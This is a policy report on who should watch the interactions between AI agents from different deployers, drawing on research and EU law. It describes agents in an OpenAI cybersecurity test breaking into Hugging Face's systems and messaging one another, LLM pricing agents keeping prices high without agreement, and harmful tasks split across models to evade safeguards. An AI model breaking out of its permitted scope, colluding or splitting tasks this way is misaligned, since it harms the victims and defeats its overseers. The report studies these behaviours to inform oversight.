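# Who is responsible for watching interactions between AI systems that no single deployer controls

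## Why can nobody see how AI agents from different companies interact?

AI agents are software systems built on AI models that plan and take actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Companies use them to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some people now let them shop or manage accounts. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task and permissions. Deployers usually rent the underlying model from a model provider, the company that hosts it and processes the agent's calls to it. Agents from different deployers are beginning to trade, share tools and pass data to one another. Each company can watch its own side of these interactions, but it is much less clear who can see the whole interaction and who is responsible for monitoring it.

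An intrusion in July 2026 shows the difficulty fairly precisely, because both companies involved later published what they had known and when. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agents in an internal test of its models' cybersecurity skills, and neither intended the intrusion nor knew of it. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion, stopped it, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company had told law enforcement, but it could not name the model behind the agents or the organisation running them.

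OpenAI's staff learned of the incident from that disclosure. According to a later OpenAI technical report, they contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted them to odd activity in their own research systems, which they traced to the cybersecurity test but did not connect with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) listed the date OpenAI realised this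 among the things outsiders still did not know on 29 July.

Each company held evidence that meant little without the other's. Nine days passed between the first compromise and the match, including four after Hugging Face had gone public.

This case was also easy in several ways. OpenAI had deployed all the agents and provided the models, so there was only one company to find, and it had the logs. Both firms employ capable security staff who wanted to solve the problem. If the agents had belonged to five deployers using models from three providers, no single email could have settled it.

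Some of the delay had nothing to do with company boundaries. In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another. Responders saw it again on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. This was an ordinary failure to pass information up within one organisation, which an outside watcher might not have fixed.

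Even without that failure, it would be hard to attribute an observed action to a particular agent and the deployer behind it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the Hugging Face intrusion as their example. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The researchers concede that human attackers pose the same difficulty, and that investigators can solve individual cases slowly, through the usual records and legal process. But they worry that agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them one by one.

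### How agents reach each other

Agents make much of this contact through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives an agent a common way to connect to outside tools and data (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic). Google launched the second, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts A2A, the standard lets an agent publish a card describing what it can do, so that other agents can find it and hand it tasks without a human go-between. The foundation also hosts MCP, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the two together as a way to spare businesses from building every connection themselves.

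Making agents easier to connect does not let a company see more of what other companies' agents do. Suppose a retailer's agent hands a task to a shipping firm's agent over A2A. The retailer can log the request and the reply. But the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe what the shipping firm's agent calls on inside its own process. That process may well include a third company's tools.

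AI agents from different companies probably interact less today than the excitement suggests. In mid-2026, researchers at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, consulted people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups and found that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Most firms ran either internal assistants whose work a person could check, or tightly restricted customer-facing agents. The contact that does occur is often incidental, such as when two agents edit the same document or a customer's personal agent contacts a service desk built for humans.

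### Three tiers of shared control

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is the most systematic account so far of who can see and do what when AI agents interact. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the report for the Australian government, stresses in a summary of the same name the report's starting premise that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system.

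Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, an insurer whose agents pass claims along an internal pipeline can read all the logs, change any agent's permissions and shut down the pipeline.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules that they either agree among themselves or accept from a platform. A manufacturer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent on such a platform. Each firm controls its own agent and cannot inspect the other's, but the shared rules can require disclosure or joint testing, and whoever runs the platform can monitor exchanges between the two agents.

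In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents meet without any shared authority or rules. A deployer may not know whether the other party is an agent or, if it is, whom it works for. Reid and colleagues think distrust is the sensible default. Some participants may voluntarily adopt common standards, which can produce polycentric governance, where several independent authorities provide oversight and none controls the whole. The registries and reputation systems this would need are mostly immature.

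Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation moves into a more open tier by choosing to operate there, but the July intrusion does not fit this well. OpenAI chose a closed test, and its agents left that test for the open internet without anyone's permission. Hugging Face, which had made no decision about OpenAI's agents, then had to deal with them. The tiers are a good guide to what a deployer can control when things go to plan, but they are less useful to a bystander trying to work out which tier it is in.

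Each deployer sees its own agents, but nobody sees the pattern they form together. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap in their discussion of federated governance. They argue that some failures lie in the interactions between agents and not in any one of them, so a deployer that checks its own agents perfectly will still miss these failures. Catching them requires an instrument that gathers data across the whole population. Their example is malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. Each affected company notices something small, perhaps an unexpected call to a service or a strangely worded action, and has no reason to think that dozens of other companies have noticed something small as well.

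The other is what they call the "absence of convening authority". In an open environment, no central party has the authority to make agents carry identification, shut them down across deployments, or set any other rule for everyone. Safeguards exist only where someone volunteers to build them, so they will always miss some agents. For example, a commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer.

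The monitoring gap and the absence of a convening authority call for different remedies. Members of a shared platform may be unable to see how their agents interact, but they have the authority to fix this and could vote to pool their incident reports. On the open internet, pooling is voluntary, and there is no central platform from which to monitor those who don't take part. Reid and colleagues describe methods for monitoring under those conditions as being at an early stage, and they make no policy recommendation about who should fill the gap.

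### What each party sees today

Many parties see some of these interactions, so "nobody can see" is a slight exaggeration, but their views are not combined. The table lists the main parties. A web infrastructure company here means a firm that carries and filters traffic for other people's websites. The rows for marketplaces, payment networks and web infrastructure companies are partly inferred from what passes through their systems, because direct evidence about them is more limited.

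| Party | What it sees | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer | Its own agents' instructions, permissions and logs | The inner workings of other firms' agents; the pattern all the agents form together; sometimes agents that its own staff run without approval |
| Model provider | Each call to its model: the text in and out, the time and the customer's account | Much of what the agent then does in the world; calls to other providers' models |
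| Tool registry | Which tools people publish, and often how many downloads they get | Whether agents use a downloaded tool, for whom and for what; private tools |
| Marketplace | Listings, bids, orders and accounts on its own platform | Dealings elsewhere; which accounts are agents or share an owner, unless it checks |
| Payment network | Payments, including those that a recognised agent makes | The bargaining before the payment; undeclared agents; payments by other routes |
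| Web infrastructure company | Requests to the sites it serves, and any label an agent attaches | The task behind a request; agents that attach no label |
| Affected party | The harmful actions, and the accounts and traffic they came from | The model provider, and the customer account behind the agent |
| Government | Reports that companies and victims make; public data | Private deployments and most everyday agent activity |

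Many agents depend on model providers, but a provider may see only part of what those agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. The researchers had no reliable way to join separate requests into one agent's session. When the model ordered a financial trade, they could not tell whether the trade went through or was part of a simulation. They estimated that only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but they based this on the requests and did not check what happened afterwards.

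This also affects tracing schemes. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider's log records a session identifier for every call. Anthropic could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but not in agents that its customers had built. Tracing could still work without complete sessions, because a log can tie a single call to an account, but a provider sees more when it also built the agent.

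Deployers do not always know which agents are running on their own machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) covers agents that employees run on company machines without approval, and gives a small example of how a search can miss them. The detector in its evaluation reads configuration files in the user's profile, so it misses any tool connection that a software project declares in its own folder. A company without a full list of its agents cannot report on their dealings with outsiders.

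Public tool registries offer a broader but shallow view. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gathered 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs through which agents reach tools. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of those servers, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. The set of available servers also changes quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports over 21,000 publicly reachable servers in dedicated registries, and 41.6% of the servers confirmed in the study were gone when checked again about three days later, so a week-old list would probably include many that no longer exist.

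Payment networks have gone furthest in telling agents and humans apart. Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase. The service covers only agents that enrol. Stein counted 47 public tool servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards tools for paying directly in cryptocurrency, which card networks would not see.

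Labels on web traffic have the same limit. An honest deployer can have its agent identify itself when it requests a page, but other agents can access the site as if they were human visitors. Reid and colleagues note that the usual tests for telling people from machines increasingly fail against capable agents.

Governments have some information about AI agents. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked payment tools as part of a trial with the British government's financial authorities, and argues that regulators could use the method to spot trends early. The method might well do that, but it would not show two agents bargaining, because it only counts available tools. In the Hugging Face case, the only government role on record at the time of the first disclosure was receiving the victim's report.

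### Two figures worth checking

Two statistics in the Gradient Institute report are often used to describe the agent population, but each has a narrower meaning than it seems to.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in early 2026. Reid and colleagues cite it as some evidence that agents can fabricate identities, because researchers found only around 17,000 humans behind more than 1.5 million agents. The figures come from *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, a cloud security firm whose staff found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed about 17,000 owner accounts, or 88 agents per owner. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

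The 1.5 million figure counts registered agents, not working ones. One person owning 88 agents isn't fabrication unless those agents pose as strangers to one another. Moltbook's operator had the ownership data all along, but the public saw only the 1.5 million figure. Outsiders learned how many people owned the agents because of a security mistake, which Wiz then helped to fix.

The other figure concerns the tools. Reid and colleagues report that signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and infer that other agents, rather than human operators, increasingly stock the directories agents draw on. Stein's original percentages cover only newly created servers. Of those created in January 2025, 6% showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, compared with 62% of those created in February 2026. Across all servers in the sample, the share was 28%.

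A server that Stein counted as AI-assisted may still have been written mostly by a person. He counted a server if its public records held any one of several traces, such as a coding agent credited as co-author of a change or a settings file for an AI coding tool. The settings file alone was enough, even if the AI wrote very little. The method also misses assistance that leaves no trace, and Stein regards the result as an underestimate. The steep rise is hard to doubt, but it shows that people increasingly build agent tools with AI help, not that agents are filling the registries on their own.

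### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible for what agents do to one another may want to know who caused a harm, or who is liable for it and must pay or face a penalty. Or they may be asking who has a duty to watch for harm before anyone knows whether it will happen or whose agents will be involved.

The July intrusion shows that causing an incident, being liable for it and watching for it are separate matters. Agents from OpenAI's test caused the intrusion, though it took until 20 July to establish that. Liability depends on the law of the places concerned. The security teams at both companies were watching their own systems, and both eventually raised an alarm. Comparing the two sets of evidence was a further task, left to whoever thought of doing it.

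Unlike in that case, there may often be no single culprit. Reid and colleagues give the example of energy-trading agents that all draw on one reservoir. Each agent takes an amount that makes sense for its own task, but together they run the water down. Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them seems responsible for it. Each agent caused a little of the shortage, and there may be no one to hold liable because no single contribution was decisive. The problem is worse with AI agents because the contributors may not know of one another, and each may have a log that shows nothing wrong.

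A duty to monitor interactions between AI agents does not depend on establishing who caused a problem. An organization that did not contribute to the problem can still watch for it and raise the alarm while there is time to limit the damage. But an organization that neglects this duty may be held liable, which could make companies reluctant to volunteer.

A cross-agent overseer is any body with the duty to watch interactions between agents of different deployers. It could be a regulator, a platform, an industry association, or several bodies that each hold part of the duty.

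## Which harms show up only across systems?

The case for a cross-agent overseer depends on the claim that someone could inspect every agent separately, find nothing wrong with any, and still miss a harm. Two booksellers accidentally tested this claim in 2011 with pricing software far simpler than an AI agent.

The biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon sellers' pricing in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reprints. A researcher in his laboratory went to buy an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, and found two new copies, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out the pattern by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

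Each rule looks sensible alone. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its good customer ratings to attract an order, so it needed a markup to cover buying the book elsewhere. If the rival's price had stayed fixed, either rule would have produced a single, stable price.

The two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 in every round, a rise of about 27%. A price starting at $100 would reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, about 237,000 times as much, after ln(237,000) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 52 rounds, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day. The prices Eisen recorded fit the rules closely. At the first sighting, bordeebook's price works out at about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds take it to the peak. Any two rules like these will raise prices if the product of their multipliers is above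 1.

Neither seller could have found the fault by checking its own rule. Anyone who compared the two rules could have found it with simple arithmetic, and Eisen found it from public prices without seeing either rule. The example therefore supports a fairly weak version of the claim, that checking agents separately can miss a harm that comparing two of them would catch.

### Prices that nobody agreed

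A $23 million textbook is an obvious malfunction. Prices that settle somewhat too high are harder to spot, because they look like ordinary business.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), in a simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set. The researchers compared the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone.

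The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. One set reminded the agent that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The other only repeated the point about profit, and it led to higher prices, with total profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. To find out why, the researchers restarted the simulation from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In the original runs, agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts that faded over several periods, which is how firms sustain high prices without an agreement in economic theory. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

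A compliance officer would probably approve either set of instructions. Reading the agents' notes would help a little, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war.

It is less clear how well this carries over to real markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Two identical, patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one agent optimized only for the short term, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. An LLM agent facing an older type of learning algorithm also failed to keep prices high. Differences in model size gave buyers almost no protection, because the smaller model followed the larger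 one and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report that their own result survives when firms use different kinds of pricing agent, so the two papers don't fully agree on how much variety helps.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that inspecting single agents is not enough. They varied how each firm deployed its model. Agents that chose a price every period, from a raw history including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed well above cost. The outcome depended on the opponent as well as the agent.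 Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover more than the prompts and the underlying models.

There is little field evidence. Keppo and colleagues consider LLM pricing too recent for large-scale public data. For older pricing algorithms, they cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted them. This is close to a harm that shows up only across systems, since an inspector could not tell from one adopting seller's software whether customers were paying more. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but this could be because AI helps each firm set prices, without any interaction between systems.

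### Conventions in groups of agents

Agents may also settle on shared habits, such as standard terms or an idea of what counts as a serious offer. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied a very simple version of this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

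The groups reliably agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won much more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had shown no significant preference when the researchers asked single agents for a first choice.

The cause appeared in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from even. By its third encounter, it picked M 56.3% of the time. The agent had started to treat mirror-image histories differently. If it had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but this one chose it only 45.1% of the time. Agents that met M more often then played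 it more often, which strengthened the asymmetry.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues from this experiment that inspecting every agent could still miss the preference that ends up governing the group. That is right if inspecting an agent means asking for its first choice. But someone who fed a single agent the right invented histories would find the asymmetry, as Baronchelli and his coauthors did. It is hard to know which histories to try because there are so many. With five remembered encounters, there are 1,024 possible histories for two letters and 10 billion for ten.

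An inspector would also need to know which agents meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates large groups using choice probabilities that researchers had extracted from four models, since querying live models would cost too much at that scale. Such simulations closely reproduce the behaviour of live groups, so the group's preference follows from the agents' individual tendencies and the pattern of their meetings. Each deployer knows only its own agents' tendencies and meetings.

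Small tests could also mislead. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a follow-up to the letter experiment found that the collective preference strengthens as groups grow. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. A trial with two dozen agents might therefore show healthy variety that would disappear among thousands. The original experiment used one model per group, but mixing models may not restore the variety. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested mixed groups across seven model families and found that the stronger model's convention took over.

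Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that the agents in the letter experiment organised themselves. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents may therefore have been repeating what their training data contained about such games. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models all took the game to involve a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. They add that knowledge of the game does not explain why a group favours one letter over another. The reply is persuasive on that last point,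 which is the one that matters for oversight, because customers facing a lopsided convention would hardly care whether it emerged from the agents' interactions or came from their training data.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies groups of 20 to 500 agents that choose between opposing opinions. In larger groups, the majority's influence held steady or grew slightly, while the models' own leanings weakened. The paper infers that large groups are at least as likely as small ones to reach a bad consensus.

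Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure when a group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guessed a number, aiming for the guesses to add up to a hidden target. They could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of Riedl's measures is:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

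V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, knowing the group's current error reduces uncertainty about its next error by more than the sum of the reductions from knowing each agent's guess separately.

Riedl tested 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for group-level structure. Only about 3.5% of the groups gave a significant result individually, which is less than the 5% expected by chance, so the test could reveal very little about any particular group. Pooling all 600 gave an extremely significant result, which is hard to square with the low individual rate. A version of the measure corrected for statistical bias was above zero in all three experimental conditions and is probably better evidence. Groups coordinated more stably when Riedl gave each agent a persona and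 told it to consider what the others might do. The study shows that group-level structure can exist, but it provides little evidence about harm because it covers a single task in which coordination was the goal.

### Deals that look fair one at a time

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. No human stepped in during the bargaining. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the 186 deals that the agents struck in one of them. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

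For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these gaps are large. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Yet when participants later rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance.

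This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and a bigger survey might have picked up some dissatisfaction. But people could easily miss the gap. A participant could judge whether $38 was reasonable for a broken bike, but had no way to know that a different agent would have got $65. The buyer and seller would not have discovered this even if they had compared notes. Finding the gap required many similar deals and a record of which model had negotiated each one.

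### Splitting up a harmful task

A person can also cause harm by dividing work between agents. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that someone could break a harmful task into parts, give each part to the model best suited to it, and succeed far more often than with either model alone. The more capable model might see only harmless requests. Its provider could test it thoroughly and correctly find it safe, yet misjudge what people could do by combining it with another model.

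The models in those tests are long out of date, but the logic does not depend on the particular models. Later work has widened the concern to groups of agents that nobody is directing. Reid and colleagues, for instance, warn that groups of agents could acquire collective abilities that no single agent has and no deployer approved. There is much less evidence for this than for deliberate misuse, where a human supplies the plan.

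### Sorting harms by who could see them

The usual map of this territory is Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict means that agents with different goals do. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in the pricing experiments. The taxonomy also names seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

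- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in a few agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition favours agents with undesirable traits.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents adapt to one another in feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make credible promises, and so miss out on mutual gains.
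- **Emergent agency:** a combination of harmless systems develops new goals or abilities.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents open up new ways to attack or be attacked.

The booksellers are a clear case of destabilising dynamics, and the divided task involves both emergent agency and security. These categories describe why something goes wrong, but they don't identify who could notice, because a feedback loop may run inside one company, between two, or across a whole market. Sorting harms by the evidence needed to see them is more useful for deciding who should watch.

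| Who could see it | Harm | Evidence needed | Basis so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One party | An error spreads through a company's own chain of agents | That company's logs | Reid and colleagues' analysis of internal systems |
| Two parties comparing notes | One company's agents break into another's systems | Both companies' logs | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| Two parties comparing notes | Two pricing rules drive each other upwards | Both sellers' prices | The 2011 booksellers |
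| Two parties comparing notes | Someone splits a harmful task between two providers' models | Both providers' records, matched to one customer | Tests by Jones and colleagues |
| Population level | Prices stay high across a market without any agreement | Prices, costs and pricing methods of most sellers | Simulations, and field data on older algorithms |
| Population level | Agents adopt a biased convention | Many agents' choices over time | Simulations |
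| Population level | People with weaker agents get worse terms | Many similar deals, and the model behind each | Project Deal |

"Population level" describes how much evidence is needed, and a single organisation may already hold that evidence. Anthropic could measure the gap in Project Deal because it ran the whole market and assigned the models. An ordinary marketplace might have the prices but not know which model was acting for each account.

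Two parties are also not always willing to share what they know. The only two sellers in a market could in principle discover together that their agents are keeping prices high, but they profit from those prices, and competition law makes it risky to discuss them. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice that companies should not publicly disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a form of collusion.

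### How much of this has actually happened?

A sceptic could accept all of these experiments and still doubt that the population-level harms matter much yet. The booksellers and the Hugging Face intrusion are real incidents, but in both cases combining evidence from two sides was enough to show the harm. The 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading helped send US share prices plunging for a few minutes, affected a whole market, but it involved trading programs rather than LLM agents. The other evidence comes mostly from simulations and one office experiment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) bases its list of risks partly on imagined scenarios about power grids and welfare systems, and describes the research as just beginning. Companies still rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose. If five sellers are enough to bring prices almost down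 to the competitive level, ordinary competition may also solve much of the pricing problem.

Incident records are a biased sample because companies and victims report only what they can see. A harm that nobody can see from one or two positions would rarely be recorded. This explains why evidence of such harms might be missing, but it doesn't show that they exist.

A stronger reply is that the artificial part of the simulations was the market, since the agents ran on models that companies could use, including commercial ones. The open question is whether real markets have the same features, such as a handful of sellers with similar software and an interest in the long run. Some probably do. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and many air routes have only a few carriers. The field evidence on older algorithms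 also suggests that the effect occurs outside the laboratory.

The sceptic's argument is therefore a good reason to start by helping pairs of companies share information, which is easier than watching a whole market and would have shortened the Hugging Face investigation. But it would do little about high prices, because the companies that hold the evidence profit from those prices.

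## Does any law already make someone watch?

By December 2026, several laws required companies to watch their own AI systems. The European Union's AI Act will also require some companies to consider how their systems interact with other people's. But no general AI law in Europe or the United States seems to make anyone watch the agents of many deployers together.

### The AI Act's sentence about interaction

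The AI Act divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into use, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal purposes. These definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. One company can hold both roles, as when a retailer builds a pricing agent on a rented model for its own use. The company renting out the model has separate duties.

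Most of the monitoring duties cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or keeps critical infrastructure safe. Its examples do not include agents that shop, bargain or set the price of ordinary goods. The Act's annex does include one kind of pricing, for life and health insurance.

Article 72 comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse the system's "interaction with other AI systems".

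Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applications, and applicants start using their own agents to write them. The applications come to resemble whatever the screening agent rewards, and its scores become much less informative. The company, as its provider, would plausibly have to look into this, but only from its own side. Article 72 gives it no right to see the logs of the applicants' agents, and the makers of those agents may have no duty to analyse anything. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, points out that the Act also has no mechanism for providers to share what they find.

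Hardly anyone has to do even this yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

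The amendments did not formally postpone Article 72. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk, so the duty appears to exist without yet applying to anyone. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will also stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be the obvious place to explain what analysing an interaction involves.

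Article 73 covers reporting after something goes wrong. Once the provider of a high-risk system establishes that the system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely, it must tell the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. A serious incident means one of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
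- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

High prices do not fit easily into any of these. The causal link is also hard to establish when harm arises from interactions between agents. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure only 53.5% of the time. A provider that has only its own logs would probably do worse. Each provider would report what it could see, and Nugteren concludes that no authority would receive a complete account.

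The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would count linked components as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. This would stop a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring tool into several agents that each seem harmless. It would not cover agents under separate control that happen to affect one another.

### Model providers and the AI Office

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate the models and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

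A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Nugteren, the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers should test for, and its suggested safeguards include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) describes the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge these risks.

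For now, this is more useful than Article 72 because companies have to act on it. But a test of one model's tendencies can be misleading. In the pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, prices depended on how each firm had set up its agent and which opponent it faced, and a model provider usually controls neither.

The AI Office also supervises some complete AI systems, and the July amendments specified its powers over them. It can demand information, inspect business premises, and order a company to keep data and explain its system. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

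Whether the AI Office supervises a system depends on who built it. If a Spanish retailer uses an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a Spanish authority supervises the retailer. If the retailer builds its own agent on OpenAI's model, the Spanish authority supervises the retailer as both builder and user of the agent. The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

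These are powers to check whether a particular company complies with the Act. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open an investigation, and a group of compliant agents provides none. The amended text also limits its use of the information it collects this way to the purposes of the Act, which seems to prevent it from passing evidence of a pricing pattern to a competition authority.

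The AI Office is at least asking about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about theirs. It is less clear how the Act applies to incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. The Act exempts the testing of models and systems before they go on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a closed test that escaped meets that condition.

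### How financial supervisors watch shared suppliers

EU financial law offers a better example of watching a population. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to its supervisor.

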